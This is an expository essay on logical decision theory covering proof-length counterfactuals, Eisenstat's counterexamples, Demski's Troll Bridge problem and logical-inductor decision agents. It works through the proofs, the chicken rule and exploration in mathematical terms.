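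Fallenstein's agent is a form of modal UDT. It goes through the payoffs from highest to lowest. For each one, it checks whether PA proves that action 1 yields it, then whether PA proves that action 2 does. It takes the first action for which there is such a proof. As with Benson-Tilsen's agents, starting from the highest payoff has the effect of the chicken rule.

Let Q be the statement A = 1 → □(A ≠ 1), "if the agent takes action 1, then PA proves that it does not".

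1. Reason inside PA, and suppose that Q is provable. Action 1 pays 0 whenever PA proves A ≠ 1, so A = 1 → U = 0 is provable too.
2. Suppose also that the agent takes action 1. PA proves A = 2 → U = 5 from the text of U, so the search stops at a payoff of 5 at the latest. The agent must have found a proof that action 1 yields 10 or 5.
3. PA therefore proves two different payoffs for action 1, and so it proves A ≠ 1.
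4. This shows that Q is true if Q is provable. By Löb's theorem, PA proves Q, and with it A = 1 → U = 0.

The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, although a program that simply returned 1 would get 10. PA does not prove the opposite conditional, A = 1 → U ≠ 0. If it did, PA would also prove A ≠ 1, and the agent would take action 1 at the first check. The conjecture therefore gives the wrong payoff here as well.

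Fallenstein's example also exposes a weakness in the optimality result for proof-based agents. The result guarantees nothing when PA proves no payoff for some action. But in Fallenstein's problem, PA proves exactly one payoff for each action, and the agent takes the action with the higher one. Its choice is optimal by the standard of what PA proves, and the proofs contain no sign that one of the payoffs is wrong.

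One defence of the conjecture is that counterfactuals might be relative to a state of knowledge, an idea the workshop's participants had discussed. People who are confident that PA is consistent regard its consistency as settled, however the agent acts. Someone who reasons only in PA cannot treat it as settled, and so might think the agent's choice controls it. On this view, "action 1 would yield 10" is correct for the first group, and "action 1 would yield 0" is correct for someone who reasons only in PA.

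Eisenstat doubted this. If the trouble were only that PA cannot settle whether it is consistent, PA should not prove any particular payoff for action 1. But it proves that the payoff would be 0, as though the action had a causal influence on the consistency of arithmetic. That gap in PA explains why it does not prove that the payoff would be 10, but not why anyone should read the proof of 0 as a counterfactual. The backward step in that proof is a reason not to read it that way.

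### The revived conjecture

A defender of the conjecture could still appeal to Garrabrant's reservation about stronger systems. Let PA+1 again be PA with the consistency of PA as an axiom. PA+1 has a very short proof of A = 1 → U = 10, because U is defined to be 10 when A = 1 and PA is consistent. That short proof is also the reason people reject a payoff of 0, so Eisenstat's example seems to be of the kind that Garrabrant wanted to exclude. But PA+1 contains PA, so it also proves A = 1 → U = 0. Together they imply that the agent does not take action 1, so anyone who reasons in PA+1 about what action 1 would yield is reasoning from inconsistent premises.

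LaVictoire proposed to accept the inconsistency and measure how long it takes to show up. He had worked out the idea with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell at another MIRI workshop, which MIRI dates to 28–30 August 2015. LaVictoire (2015), in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, starts from a set of axioms S and writes d(φ) for the length of the shortest proof of φ from S, which is infinite if there is none. The valuation of φ is then

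ν(φ) = d(¬φ) / (d(¬φ) + d(φ)).

He reads it as the "probability" that φ would hold if S did. When S is consistent, every theorem gets 1 and every refuted statement gets 0. When S is inconsistent, it proves both φ and ¬φ, and the one with the shorter proof gets the higher value. If φ takes 100 symbols to prove and ¬φ takes 9,900, the valuation of φ is 9,900/10,000, or 0.99.

For Eisenstat's problem, the premises are PA, the consistency of PA, and A = 1. U = 10 follows from these and the text of U in a few steps. To prove U = 0, one would first have to derive Gödel's second theorem, use it to show that the agent takes action 2 if PA is consistent, and then use the contradiction with A = 1. LaVictoire therefore expects a valuation near 1 for U = 10 and near 0 for U = 0, though he notes that he may have overlooked a much shorter proof. He expects the same result for Fallenstein's example. The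 backward inference from the action to the proof search is still valid, but it requires a longer proof, so the valuation gives it little weight.

The revived conjecture generalises this treatment. PA+2 is PA+1 plus the statement that PA+1 is consistent, and so on up to PA+k. For an agent and a world whose behaviour depends only on what such theories prove, LaVictoire conjectured that for large enough k, the correct counterfactuals "if A = a, then U = u" are those for which U = u has a high valuation given PA+k and A = a. The conjecture is about how an outside observer should judge the agent's options. He did not say how an agent that used the valuations itself would behave.

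The valuations behave only partly like probabilities. If φ, ψ or the negation of either has a proof much shorter than the shortest contradiction from S, then the values of "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ" add up to roughly the value of φ, as probabilities would. LaVictoire sketches a case with no such short proof, in which those two values add up to at least 0.79 but the value of φ is only 0.67. There is still some protection against contradictory verdicts, because if a short proof shows that two payoffs differ, they cannot both have valuations much above two thirds.

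The longer the shortest proof of a contradiction is, the closer valuations can get to 0 or 1. If that proof has length c, every valuation lies between 1/(c + 2) and (c + 1)/(c + 2). LaVictoire finds this reasonable for some examples. A mathematician could say a fair amount about a world in which Fermat's Last Theorem is false, because refuting that takes a very long proof, but hardly anything about a world in which 1 + 1 = 3. The bound fits the history of set theory less well. Before Bertrand Russell published his paradox, mathematicians reasoned mostly coherently from axioms that led to a contradiction within a few lines, because they had not noticed it. One reader suggested measuring length by how long a particular reasoner would take to find a proof. This would fit the historical case better, but it would make counterfactuals depend on the reasoner.

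### Eisenstat's second counterexample

Eisenstat found a problem for the revived conjecture too, though strictly speaking his example applies to a stronger version whose premises include the soundness of PA. LaVictoire nevertheless added a note to his post saying that the revived conjecture fails.

Let X be a statement of arithmetic unrelated to the decision, such as the claim that some enormous number is prime, where neither X nor ¬X has a proof shorter than some length L, even assuming that PA is sound. If the agent takes action a, it gets 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false. Any other action gives it 5. The agent takes a if PA has a proof shorter than L that a yields 10, and otherwise it takes b. Such a proof would amount to a short proof of X, so the agent finds none, takes b and gets 5.

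Now take as premises PA, the soundness of PA, and A = a.

1. The agent takes a only if PA has a short proof of A = a → U = 10. So there is such a proof.
2. PA is sound, so A = a → U = 10 is true.
3. Therefore U = 10.

These three steps are very short and do not depend on whether X is true. A proof of U = 0 would have to establish ¬X, and there should be no short way to do that if X is unrelated to the decision. This is an intuition, since the premises are inconsistent and might allow a short proof of ¬X. If the intuition is right, the valuation of U = 10 is close to 1 even when X is false, although the text of U then gives 0 for action a. If X says that a certain composite number is prime, the valuation implies that taking action a would make that number prime.

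Step 1 makes the same error as before by inferring the success of the proof search from the action. That inference needed a longer proof in the first counterexample, where the consistency axiom meant it had to use Gödel's theorem. Here the soundness axiom makes the proof short. Eisenstat later said this counterexample was not deep, because it is easy to produce statements that are hard to evaluate. Proof length had served as a rough measure of which mathematical facts come first and which depend on them, but a fact can be hard to prove without depending on anything the agent does.

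A commenter on LaVictoire's post did not find the example decisive. He first thought the conclusion U = 10 was natural, since a short proof must exist if the agent takes a. He then recognised the backward reasoning that had defeated the original conjecture, and considered banning it. One could replace every copy of the agent's code with a fixed action but, as in Nesov's example, this loses the link to a different program that checks the same mathematical facts as the agent. Working out what that program would do requires reasoning from the agent's action to the facts behind it, and from those facts to the other program. The commenter decided that some backward reasoning is needed and kept the conjecture as the best candidate available.

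This is a difficulty for Eisenstat's diagnosis. A rule that blocks all inference from the action to its mathematical causes would give the right answer in both of his examples, but UDT would lose the feature that lets it handle Newcomb's problem with an unfamiliar-looking predictor. A satisfactory rule has to allow inferences from the supposed action to the predictor's output but block inferences to the consistency of PA or the truth of X. Proof length can't distinguish the two kinds of inference, since the wrong inference can have the shorter proof.

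### Counterfactual induction

*Counterfactual Induction* nevertheless builds proof-length counterfactuals into a variant of a logical inductor, an algorithm that prices mathematical statements in a simulated market. The aim is to have well-defined prices for what would hold in an impossible world.

An ordinary logical inductor can already give a conditional probability, by dividing the price of "φ and ψ" by the price of φ. But it learns to recognise whole families of false statements and prices them near zero long before it has refuted each one. When the price of φ is that low, traders can distort the ratio at almost no cost, and there are no good guarantees about its value. The post adds that people do not seem to calculate this way. When asked how a shortage of Estonian lumber would affect the price of pencils, they imagine the shortage and reason from there, without first estimating how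 likely it is.

The construction starts from a finite set of hypotheses H, which may be contradictory, and assigns each statement φ a value between 0 and 1. A natural first definition is the length of the shortest proof of a contradiction from H and φ, divided by the length of the shortest such proof from H alone. If H takes 10,000 symbols to refute, and H with φ takes only 100, then φ gets 0.01, because it fits badly with H. But if φ is unrelated to H, adding either φ or ¬φ does not shorten the proof, so both get a value of 1, when their values ought to add up to 1.

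*Counterfactual Induction* therefore uses the ratio, with a slight change to its denominator, only as an upper limit, and adds four more conditions:

- Statements that are equivalent given H by elementary logic alone have the same value.
- The values of φ and ¬φ add up to 1.
- H itself has the value 1.
- The value of "φ or ψ" is at most the value of φ plus the value of ψ.

The post's author was fairly sure that if elementary logic alone does not refute H, some assignment meets all five conditions, but could prove this only for the first four.

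The values need not be probabilities, because for mutually exclusive statements the last condition sets only a limit, while probability theory requires equality. Suppose exactly one of four events will happen, and every statement that it will be one of a given one, two or three of them has a value of one half. This is compatible with the last four conditions. The four statements of the form "it will be one of these three" then have values that add up to 2. In any probability distribution, their probabilities add up to 3, since each event appears in three of the statements. If the market priced them as probabilities, a trader could sell one share in each, collect 3, pay out 2 and gain 1 for certain. To avoid such losses, the market cannot use ordinary probabilities for impossible worlds.

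This solves a problem that LaVictoire's ratio left open, since it gives a market prices that traders cannot exploit even when the hypotheses are contradictory. But it does not remove the objection to proof length. Let H contain the premises of Eisenstat's second counterexample, and assume, as he did, that they do not lead quickly to a contradiction. U = 10 has a very short proof from H, so adding "U ≠ 10" to H produces a contradiction almost at once. The upper limit then forces the value of "U ≠ 10" close to 0, so U = 10 gets a value close to 1, whether X is true or false.

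## The Troll Bridge argument, for proofs and for probabilities

Eisenstat's first counterexample refuted a conjecture about proof length, but the agent in it also becomes wrongly certain that the better action is the worse one. In August 2019 Demski's *Troll Bridge* retold the example as a story, because the original was abstract and hard to find. Demski credits the results to Eisenstat and thinks, but isn't sure, that Benson-Tilsen invented the story. The post also extends the argument to agents that weigh probabilities and agents that experiment. These agents' refusal to cross the bridge is harder to excuse.

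### The bridge and the traveller as programs

Demski's payoffs are those of *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* doubled, less 10, so the choice is the same:

```
U():
    if A() = cross:
        if PA is inconsistent: return -10
        otherwise:             return 10
    otherwise: return 0

A():
    1. if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 10":  return cross
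    2. if PA proves "A() = stream → U() = 10": return stream
    3. if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 0":   return cross
    4. if PA proves "A() = stream → U() = 0":  return stream
    5. otherwise return stream
```

The agent Demski tests has a halting oracle. It compares the provable payoffs of both actions, whereas Eisenstat's simplified agent looked for a single proof. Demski's agent starts with the highest payoff, which builds in the chicken rule. This design avoids the five-and-ten problem, so Demski is testing an agent that was not already known to be broken.

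### The proof

Let C be the statement A = cross → U = −10, "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Reason inside PA. Suppose that C is provable, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only at line 1 or line 3. So PA proves that crossing yields 10, or it proves that crossing yields 0.
3. PA also proves C, so it proves two different payoffs for crossing. It therefore proves that the agent does not cross.
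4. It follows that PA is inconsistent, for a reason given below.
5. The troll therefore destroys the bridge, and U = −10.
6. So if C is provable, crossing does yield −10. PA has now proved □C → C.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.

Demski's post infers the inconsistency of PA directly from the two payoffs for crossing, and at least one reader could not follow this at first. The two payoffs don't contradict each other by themselves, because both conditionals are true if the agent doesn't cross. The reader then worked out the missing step, which depends on line 1 of the agent's code. Since PA proves that the agent doesn't cross, it also proves A = cross → U = 10, whose "if" clause is false. Whatever PA proves, it also proves to be provable, so PA proves that the search at line 1 succeeds. It then follows in PA from the code that the agent crosses, which contradicts PA's proof that it doesn't.

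Another commenter filled the gap from the opposite direction. If PA is consistent, the chicken rule ensures that PA has no proof that the agent won't cross. Step 3 produces such a proof, so PA is not consistent. In both versions, the two conditionals lead to a contradiction only because of the chicken rule.

A commenter named Stuart found a second flaw. The post applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, which is not valid in general. The theorem requires PA to prove □B → B without any extra assumption. For example, let B be a contradiction, and assume that PA is consistent. Then PA does not prove B, so □B → B follows. If Löb's theorem applied here, the consistency of PA would imply a contradiction, and PA would have proved itself inconsistent. The steps above avoid the flaw because, by step 6, the assumption that the agent crosses has become the "if" clause of C,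 and PA proves □C → C without any extra assumption.

PA proves from the text of U that taking the stream yields 0. If PA is consistent, the searches at lines 1 and 3 fail, since success at either would give crossing a second payoff and lead to the contradiction just described. The agent therefore takes the stream and gets 0. A program with only the instruction "cross" would get 10.

### What is odd about the refusal

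The agent's refusal to cross is not odd in itself, since an agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove this bridge safe. The proof of C makes no difference to what the agent does, because if PA had proved nothing about crossing, the agent would still have reached line 4 and taken the stream.

Demski, like Eisenstat in 2015, objects to the belief behind the agent's refusal to cross. The agent is certain that crossing would lead to an explosion, when in fact it would not, and it reasons as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

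Someone who cares only about results could dismiss this complaint, because the agent acts as a cautious agent should. Showing that the reasoning leads to worse results requires an agent for which crossing would be a sensible gamble. But first there is the objection that the proof might depend on an incidental detail of the agent's code.

### Does the result depend on the agent's code?

Stuart pointed out that the argument seems to need the agent's last line. If the agent crossed by default, its crossing would not imply that PA had proved a good payoff for crossing, and step 2 would fail. He was suspicious of an argument that depended so much on the agent's structure.

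Demski replied that if the agent reasoned sensibly only under some defaults, one would want a rule for choosing the right default in advance, and he doubted that such a rule could exist. He added that one can change the troll to suit the new agent, so that it destroys the bridge when PA is inconsistent or when the agent crosses by default.

A simpler answer is available for the agent above. The search at line 4 always succeeds, because the payoff of the stream follows directly from the text of U. PA can verify this, so it proves that the agent never reaches line 5, and the default could be anything. Demski made essentially the same point about a more general agent proposed by Stuart, which tries every possible payoff from the highest down. Stuart agreed that the proof still held.

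The order of the agent's checks does matter, however. Suppose that at each payoff the agent checks the stream before the bridge, so that lines 1 and 2 change places, and so do lines 3 and 4. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, the first search would succeed, and the agent would take the stream. So if this agent crosses, PA must be consistent, and the bridge holds. PA can prove this, so it proves that crossing yields 10. PA also proves that the stream yields 0. If it proved that the stream yields 10 as well, it would prove that the agent crosses, and hence that PA is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. So PA does not prove that the stream yields 10, and the agent crosses and gets 10.

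In the exchange with Stuart, Demski argued that his proof works whichever action the agent checks first. When the agent checks the stream first, his reasoning shows only that PA would prove its own inconsistency. This is weaker than PA being inconsistent, and the troll does not punish it.

A slightly different troll stops both agents from crossing. It destroys the bridge if PA proves that the agent will not cross, which is the payoff rule of Fallenstein's 2015 problem. Step 3 of the proof already establishes this condition, so the proof no longer needs the awkward step 4 or any particular order of search.

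Stuart's suspicion is partly right. No single troll catches every agent, since the program that simply crosses is safe from both of these trolls, and the troll has to fit the agent under test. Demski's general rule is that the troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", and what counts as dumb depends on how the agent decides. The objection that the agent seems to control the consistency of arithmetic no longer applies to some of the altered trolls. But the agent still rejects an action because taking it would show that something is wrong with the agent, and its only ground for this is a circular argument.

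A commenter suggested altering the troll so that it treats crossing as foolish whenever there is a proof that crossing is bad, whatever else the agent believes. Demski replied that this begs the question, because such a troll punishes every theory whose counterfactuals can differ from what is provable, and the problem is supposed to help decide whether they should differ. He wants the troll to respond to a fault that supporters of the theory would recognise. For someone who thinks that agents should act on proofs, inconsistent logic is such a fault.

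### An agent that weighs the risk

The next agent uses probabilities, so it does not need a proof that the bridge is safe. It assigns probability one to everything its logic proves and zero to everything its logic refutes. It follows EDT, with a special rule for actions with probability zero, whose conditional expected utility is undefined:

```
U():
    if A() = cross:
        if P(A() = cross) = 0: return -10
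        otherwise:             return 10
    otherwise: return 0

A():
    1. if P(A() = cross) = 0:  return cross
    2. if P(A() = stream) = 0: return stream
    3. otherwise return the action with the higher expected
       utility, or stream if the two are equal
```

Lines 1 and 2 are the probabilistic form of the chicken rule. The troll punishes the agent only for crossing under line 1, which makes it cross because it was certain that it wouldn't. If the agent crosses because crossing looks profitable, it gets 10.

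The argument has the same form as before. C is still "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Reason in the agent's logic. Suppose that C is provable, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of whatever is provable, so it gives probability zero to crossing and getting anything other than −10.
3. If crossing has a positive probability, its expected utility is therefore −10. The stream's is 0, so the agent would not have crossed at line 3.
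4. So the agent crossed at line 1, because crossing had probability zero.
5. This is the case that the troll punishes, so U = −10.
6. C is therefore true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable.

The agent is now certain of C. If its logic is sound and it gives probability zero only to statements its logic refutes, line 1 never applies. The agent compares −10 for crossing with 0 for the stream and takes the stream.

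The details of the code matter less here. Demski considers an agent that crosses when the two actions tie, and responds with a troll that also punishes crossing on a tie. The original troll seems to be enough, since −10 and 0 do not tie. The order of lines 1 and 2 also doesn't matter, because the troll responds to the agent's reason for crossing, and in step 4 only one reason is left.

Most people would expect a different calculation. The agent cannot be certain that its logic is in order, so it should allow some chance that it would cross for the bad reason. Suppose it puts this chance at 1%. Crossing then seems to be worth

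0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8,

which is far better than the stream. Yet the agent's figure is −10. The two figures are compatible because they answer different questions, as one possible assignment of the agent's probabilities shows:

| | Agent crosses | Agent takes the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing had probability zero | 1% | 0% |
| Crossing had a positive probability | 0% | 99% |

This agent is 99% sure that it is in working order. But it evaluates crossing by considering only the cases in which it crosses, and it is out of order in all of them. Raising the 99% to 99.9999% would make these cases less likely without changing what happens in them, so the expected utility of crossing would still be −10.

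The size of the loss doesn't matter either. If an explosion is worth −0.000001, crossing is worth about 9.9 by the ordinary calculation. But the agent values crossing at −0.000001, which is less than 0, so it wades through the stream. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives a similar case, in which a successful crossing is worth 1, an explosion is worth −0.0001, and the agent's initial probability of an explosion is 0.0001. Crossing is worth about 0.9999 by the ordinary calculation, but the agent still refuses to cross.

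Demski excused the proof-based agent's choice because an agent that needs proofs cannot take a calculated risk, and he criticised only its reasoning. But the probabilistic agent can take calculated risks, and he thinks it chooses the wrong action. It refuses to cross because it is certain that crossing would lead to an explosion, so the odds play no part in its decision.

### Agents that have not seen every proof

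No real agent could be certain of everything that its logic proves, because it would need to have found every proof. One commenter thought a realistic agent could therefore avoid this problem. An agent with a good rule of thumb might be 99% sure that crossing yields 10, and could then cross without proving anything. Demski replied that even an uncertain agent becomes certain of C once it finds the argument above, and its earlier 99% no longer counts. His reply requires only that the agent accept the proofs it has found and eventually find this one.

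Another commenter objected that this reply uses □ in two senses. If □C means that PA proves C, step 2 fails for a limited agent, which might cross because it has not yet found the proof. If □C means that the agent's search can find a proof of C, step 2 works. But a limited search finds only finitely many theorems, and Löb's theorem in its usual form is about everything PA proves. The commenter was puzzled that an agent with unlimited logical insight should be fooled by the troll when a more limited one might not be.

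Demski answered by pointing to Andrew Critch's version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Roughly, it applies to a series of statements, one for each length limit k. Suppose PA proves that each statement would be true if it had a proof no longer than k. Then for every k above some threshold, the statement has a proof that short. The theorem needs assumptions about how efficiently the formal system can check its own proofs. According to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), it is enough that whenever a statement has a proof of a given length, the system can prove that such a proof exists, using a proof whose length is at most polynomial in the original length.

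The same paper applies the theorem to a program that plays a game against a copy of itself. The program searches for a proof, no longer than k, that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. A proof that the programs cooperate would make them cooperate, so the bounded theorem applies, and for every k above the threshold both programs find a proof and cooperate. The circular reasoning is the same as in Troll Bridge, but here it leads to a good result.

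The bounded theorem only partly answers the objection. Demski concedes that a limited version of Troll Bridge needs further assumptions, since a limited search is not guaranteed to find the right proof. An agent with a very small limit might miss the argument and cross. But an agent with a moderate limit would probably find the argument, which is short, and refuse to cross. In Eisenstat's 2015 version with a length limit, the proof's length grew only with the logarithm of the limit. A more powerful search therefore makes the agent more likely to refuse to cross.

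### From the chicken rule to random exploration

The agent could learn that the bridge is safe by crossing it once, which suggests making it experiment. Suppose the agent faces the same bridge repeatedly, learns from what happens, and occasionally acts at random. These random trials, called exploration, are a standard way to make a learning program find out about actions it would otherwise avoid.

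Whether exploration helps depends on how the troll treats it. An agent that crosses because of a random draw has not crossed because it thought crossing was a good idea, so by Demski's general rule the troll should destroy the bridge. One might think this unfair to the exploring agent. Demski argues that exploration is a close relative of the chicken rule, and he connects the two through a series of small changes:

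- If you prove that you will not take an action, take it.
- If you give an action probability zero, take it.
- If you give an action a probability below some small number ε, take it.
- With probability ε, take the action at random.

The first two rules are the same for an agent that gives probability zero to exactly the statements it refutes. The third extends the second to actions that are merely very unlikely. An agent has little experience of what follows from such actions, so its estimates for them may be almost as useless as undefined ones. The third rule uses the agent's own probabilities to decide when it should take an action it considers unlikely, whereas the fourth uses an outside source of randomness.

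The rules also serve similar purposes. The chicken rule keeps every action logically possible from the agent's point of view, so that the agent can reason about each without contradiction. Exploration gives the agent some experience of every action, so that its estimates rest on evidence. Both rules sometimes require the agent to be willing to take an action it does not think best. If a troll may punish that willingness under one rule, it is hard to see why it may not under the other.

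The exploring agent explores in a small share of rounds, tossing a coin to decide whether to cross. In the other rounds it applies the chicken rule, and if that rule doesn't determine the action, it takes the one with the higher expected utility. The troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring or because it assigned probability zero to crossing. Let C be the statement that crossing in a particular round yields −10.

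1. Suppose that C is provable, and that the agent crosses in that round.
2. The payoff of the stream is also provable. The agent respects both proofs, so it values crossing at −10 and the stream at 0.
3. It therefore did not cross because crossing looked better. It was exploring, or it had given crossing probability zero.
4. The troll punishes both, so crossing yields −10.
5. C is true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem it is provable.

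From then on, the agent crosses only when it explores, and the bridge explodes every time. Exploration was supposed to correct the agent's mistaken belief, but it now supplies evidence for it. If the agent explores in 2% of 10,000 rounds, it will explore about 200 times, cross in about half of those, and lose about 1,000 points in all. Its record will contain no successful crossing, so it cannot learn from the record that the troll would have spared it in any of the other 9,800 rounds if it had crossed because crossing looked profitable.

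Demski notes that this proof still treats the agent as certain of everything provable, and that ordinary probability theory handles the discovery of new proofs poorly. Logical inductors better model an agent that learns mathematics over time, and according to his post, they also eventually refuse to cross.

### Why a simple learner is a different case

A typical reinforcement learning program also explores. It keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It does not prove theorems about its own code, so it does not need a chicken rule. A troll that punishes exploration can still keep it off the bridge. If the program starts with a low estimate for crossing, it will cross only when it explores, each crossing will end in an explosion, and the estimate will stay low.

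Demski argues that this is not a real instance of Troll Bridge, though it looks like one, because the outcome depends on where the program starts. Suppose it starts with a high estimate for crossing and, like the agent above, explores in 2% of rounds. In 10,000 rounds it will cross about 9,800 times because crossing looks best, gaining 10 each time, and about 100 times while exploring, losing 10 each time. Its average payoff per crossing is about 9.8, so it keeps crossing.

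An agent that reasons logically gets no such benefit from an optimistic start, because once it has found the proof, it is certain that crossing leads to an explosion. Demski would not object to an agent that stayed off the bridge because it thought PA was probably inconsistent, just as he doesn't object to a learner with a pessimistic starting estimate. The problem in Troll Bridge is that the agent becomes certain whatever its starting beliefs.

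A troll that destroys the bridge unless a record of successful crossings justifies the attempt would make failure just as unavoidable for a learner, but the learner would not be making the logical agent's mistake. No agent could make a first successful crossing, so none could build up the record. The bridge would explode whenever anyone stepped on it, and a learner that stayed away would have understood its situation correctly. Demski compares this to keeping one's hand out of a fire after being burned every time. The logical agent, by contrast, avoids a bridge that would have held if it had crossed for a good reason.

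### The chicken rule causes the problem it was meant to prevent

Every agent in these arguments follows some form of the chicken rule, and the proofs depend on it. In the first version, PA becomes inconsistent in step 4 because the agent would cross if it found a proof that it won't. In the second, if there is a proof that crossing is bad, the agent could cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll punishes crossing for that reason. An obvious response is to drop the rule.

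Without the rule, spurious proofs return, as in the five-and-ten problem. A traveller who wades through the stream if PA proves C, and otherwise crosses the bridge, would avoid even a safe bridge with no troll, because a proof of C would keep the traveller off the bridge and so make C true. This problem is worse than Troll Bridge because it can arise in an ordinary choice, and Demski says it is much more common.

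The guide *Pitfalls with Proofs* (2022), like *Achilles Heels* before it, presents the two problems as the results of opposite answers to one question, whether an agent should obey a proof that it will take a certain action. If the agent always obeys, then a proof that it will take the action would make it take the action. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists for any action. Anyone wanting to control the agent could look for the proof and show it to the agent.

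An agent that plays chicken would defy such proofs. If its logic is sound, it never finds one, but the troll can still respond to what the agent would do if it found one. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* adds that the agent fails here only if it also requires its view of what would happen if it crossed to agree with whatever it can infer from supposing that it crosses. All the agents above do this, since they use either provable conditionals or conditional probabilities.

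Demski and Garrabrant argue that being a little uncertain about everything is not a reliable substitute for the chicken rule, because spurious reasoning often survives uncertainty. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still reason spuriously within that 95%. A more complicated world doesn't help much either, because spurious proofs can be short, and they hardly get longer as the world becomes harder to predict.

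In *Troll Bridge*, Demski describes the position as a catch-22. The chicken rule blocks spurious proofs but allows another harmful proof of the same kind. One could reject the rule as a failure, but that would require another way to exclude spurious proofs, and Demski suggests that this might take a full account of logical counterfactuals. Some candidate accounts fail on variants of the same problem. In his view, proof-length counterfactuals essentially generalise the chicken rule, which is why Eisenstat could build the original example against them. Demski also mentions the possibility that Troll Bridge is too hard, and that agents which reason about themselves must remain vulnerable to it.

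## Troll Bridge for agents that learn mathematical facts over time

The probabilistic agents in *Troll Bridge* are certain of every theorem from the start. A real reasoner finds theorems one at a time and needs beliefs about statements it hasn't yet proved or disproved. Whether it also ends up in the stream depends on how its beliefs change when it finds a proof that crossing is bad. Discussions of this question have mostly modeled such a reasoner as a logical inductor.

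### A market in mathematical statements

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, since a true statement follows from anything. The laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of a consequence as of its premise, so an ideal reasoner would have to be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly give a 7 a probability of 10%.

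The solution is a simulated market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. Its price on day n is the reasoner's probability for the statement that day, so 75 cents means 75%. Meanwhile, a theorem prover publishes results. By day n, for instance, it might have published every theorem with a proof in PA of at most n characters. The traders are programs that place orders based on the prices so far. Each trader must compute its orders for day n in time polynomial in n, which is the usual meaning of "efficient".

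A trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. More precisely, the trader's holdings have a value each day under every assignment of true or false to statements that obeys elementary logic and agrees with everything published by then. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit, and Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that computes one. If a market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader could exploit it by buying one share a day. If the proof appeared on day 20, the trader would have risked at most $10, and from then on it would gain 50 cents a day without limit.

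The algorithm relies on each trader's orders changing continuously as prices change. For any such trader, there are prices at which it doesn't trade. Each day, the algorithm adds more traders to a combined "supertrader" and looks for prices at which the supertrader trades almost nothing. It also scales down orders that could put a trader further into debt than its budget allows.

Continuity also lets the market handle statements about its own prices, such as "the price of this statement is below 50 cents". Traders want to buy this statement when its price is below 50 cents, because it is then true, and sell it at 50 cents or more, because it is then false. If their orders could switch abruptly at 50 cents, no price would be stable. With continuous orders, the price can settle very close to 50 cents.

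A logical inductor's prices converge to a consistent set of probabilities. The inductor also learns patterns before it has proofs. For example, it comes to give about 10% to "the nth digit of π is a 7" for large n, if no efficient method predicts those digits. But these guarantees are about the long run, with poor bounds on how long convergence takes. Garrabrant and colleagues also point out that their algorithm does not make decisions.

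### From prices to actions

The obvious way to turn an inductor into an agent is to condition on actions. The agent faces a series of similar problems. At step n it runs the inductor for n days and compares, for each action a,

E_n(U_n | A_n = a),

the utility that the market expects given that the agent takes a. It then takes the action with the highest value. This is logical-inductor evidential decision theory, or LIEDT.

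A conditional price is a ratio with the price of the action as its denominator, so it means little when that price is close to zero. The agent therefore needs to explore. Let S_n be the statement "the price of S_n on day n is below ε", and let the agent explore whenever S_n is true. As with the 50-cent statement, the price of S_n settles near ε, and no efficient trader can predict much better than that whether S_n is true. So the agent explores in about a share ε of the rounds, and its own market cannot reliably predict which ones. If the agent takes the action it least expected in those rounds, it will keep trying every action.

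The causal variant, LICDT, makes one change. It also conditions on exploring:

E_n(U_n | A_n = a and S_n).

As in a randomised trial, an action chosen at random should carry no information about whatever usually leads the agent to choose it, so what follows the action should be its effect. When the payoff depends only on the action, and no two actions have the same payoff, the two agents converge to the same behaviour.

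In Troll Bridge, the payoff also depends on why the agent crossed. Suppose the payoffs are 10 for crossing safely, 5 for taking the stream and 0 for an explosion, and the troll destroys the bridge when the agent crosses while exploring. LICDT evaluates crossing using only exploratory crossings, which all end in an explosion, so it expects 0 from crossing and takes the stream. It reaches this conclusion without Löb's theorem. LIEDT also counts deliberate crossings, so its case is less clear.

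### Actions the agent never takes

Conditioning on actions causes problems even without a troll. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes the problem as one of actions the agent does not take, whose results nobody observes. Its example is the five-and-ten problem for an agent that conditions on its actions but does not explore.

Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It buys conditional contracts, which are refunded if their condition does not come true. It bets that taking 5 yields 5, and that taking 10 yields, say, 0. The other traders are too poor to move the prices much, so the agent takes 5. The first bet was accurate and the second is refunded, so the trader has lost nothing and can do the same in the next round. Demski and Garrabrant say that more learning or thinking does not fix the error in the five-and-ten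 problem. Here, it does not help because the only evidence against the second bet would come from taking 10.

A reader suggested adding rich traders who would keep the probability of every action above some minimum. Another replied that this wouldn't make the misleading trader lose any money. That trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes 10, and giving that action a minimum probability in the market doesn't make the agent take it.

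Exploration does make it happen, and an agent that explores learns to take 10 in nearly all other rounds. Garrabrant sees two drawbacks. An agent that makes many decisions may cause a disaster by exploring. More seriously, the agent can now take each action either deliberately or by exploring, and the consequences can differ.

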